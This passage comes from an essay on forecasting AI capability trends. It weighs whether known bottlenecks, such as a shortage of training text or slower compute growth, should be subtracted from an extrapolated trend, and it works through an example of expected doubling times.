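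Ge and colleagues presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. They were partly right, since the long-run exponential was also wrong, but it was wrong because it predicted progress that was too slow. They also clearly stated the real question of whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come along. Their model levels off because it includes no further breakthroughs, even though earlier breakthroughs helped produce the trend they were fitting.

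### Which obstacles are already in the trend?

Forecasters can resolve much of the dispute by asking whether similar obstacles arose during the period the trend covers. The slope already reflects the effect of obstacles that researchers have been overcoming at a steady rate, but not the effect of one that begins to limit progress only after the data end.

| Trend | Obstacle | Already in the trend? | What happened |
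|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Smaller transistors are harder to make | Yes, in every generation | Growth continued for decades |
| Solar installations | Each year's growth needs more buyers | Yes, every year | Growth continued |
| Airspeed record | Nobody would pay for a faster kind of engine | No | The record stopped rising |
| AI capabilities | Good training text runs short | Mostly not | New training methods took over |

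These cases are easier to sort in hindsight, and the last one shows why the distinction can't settle every case. Developers had never run short of text before, so a forecaster in 2024 had good reason to subtract something for it. But developers had seen other leading methods approach their limits and had replaced them, and the trend already included the usual rate of replacement. Whether the obstacle was new therefore depends on whether it is described as a shortage of text or, more broadly, as a leading method approaching its limits.

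The case for subtracting a bottleneck is stronger when the likely replacements depend on the same scarce input. Reinforcement learning could make up for scarce text because it mostly needs compute. Slower growth in compute would be harder to get around, because it would hold back pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments that lead to new methods. The time-horizon trend also doesn't include a slowdown in compute growth. Subtracting one is therefore much easier to justify than subtracting the next shortage of one kind of data.

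A forecaster may need to subtract only part of a known bottleneck's effect, because something unforeseen could offset it. Suppose they expect compute growth to halve, which on its own would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2. If they also see a 30% chance that something unforeseen fully offsets the slowdown, they should expect about 2.2 doublings a year on average, or one every 5.5 months.
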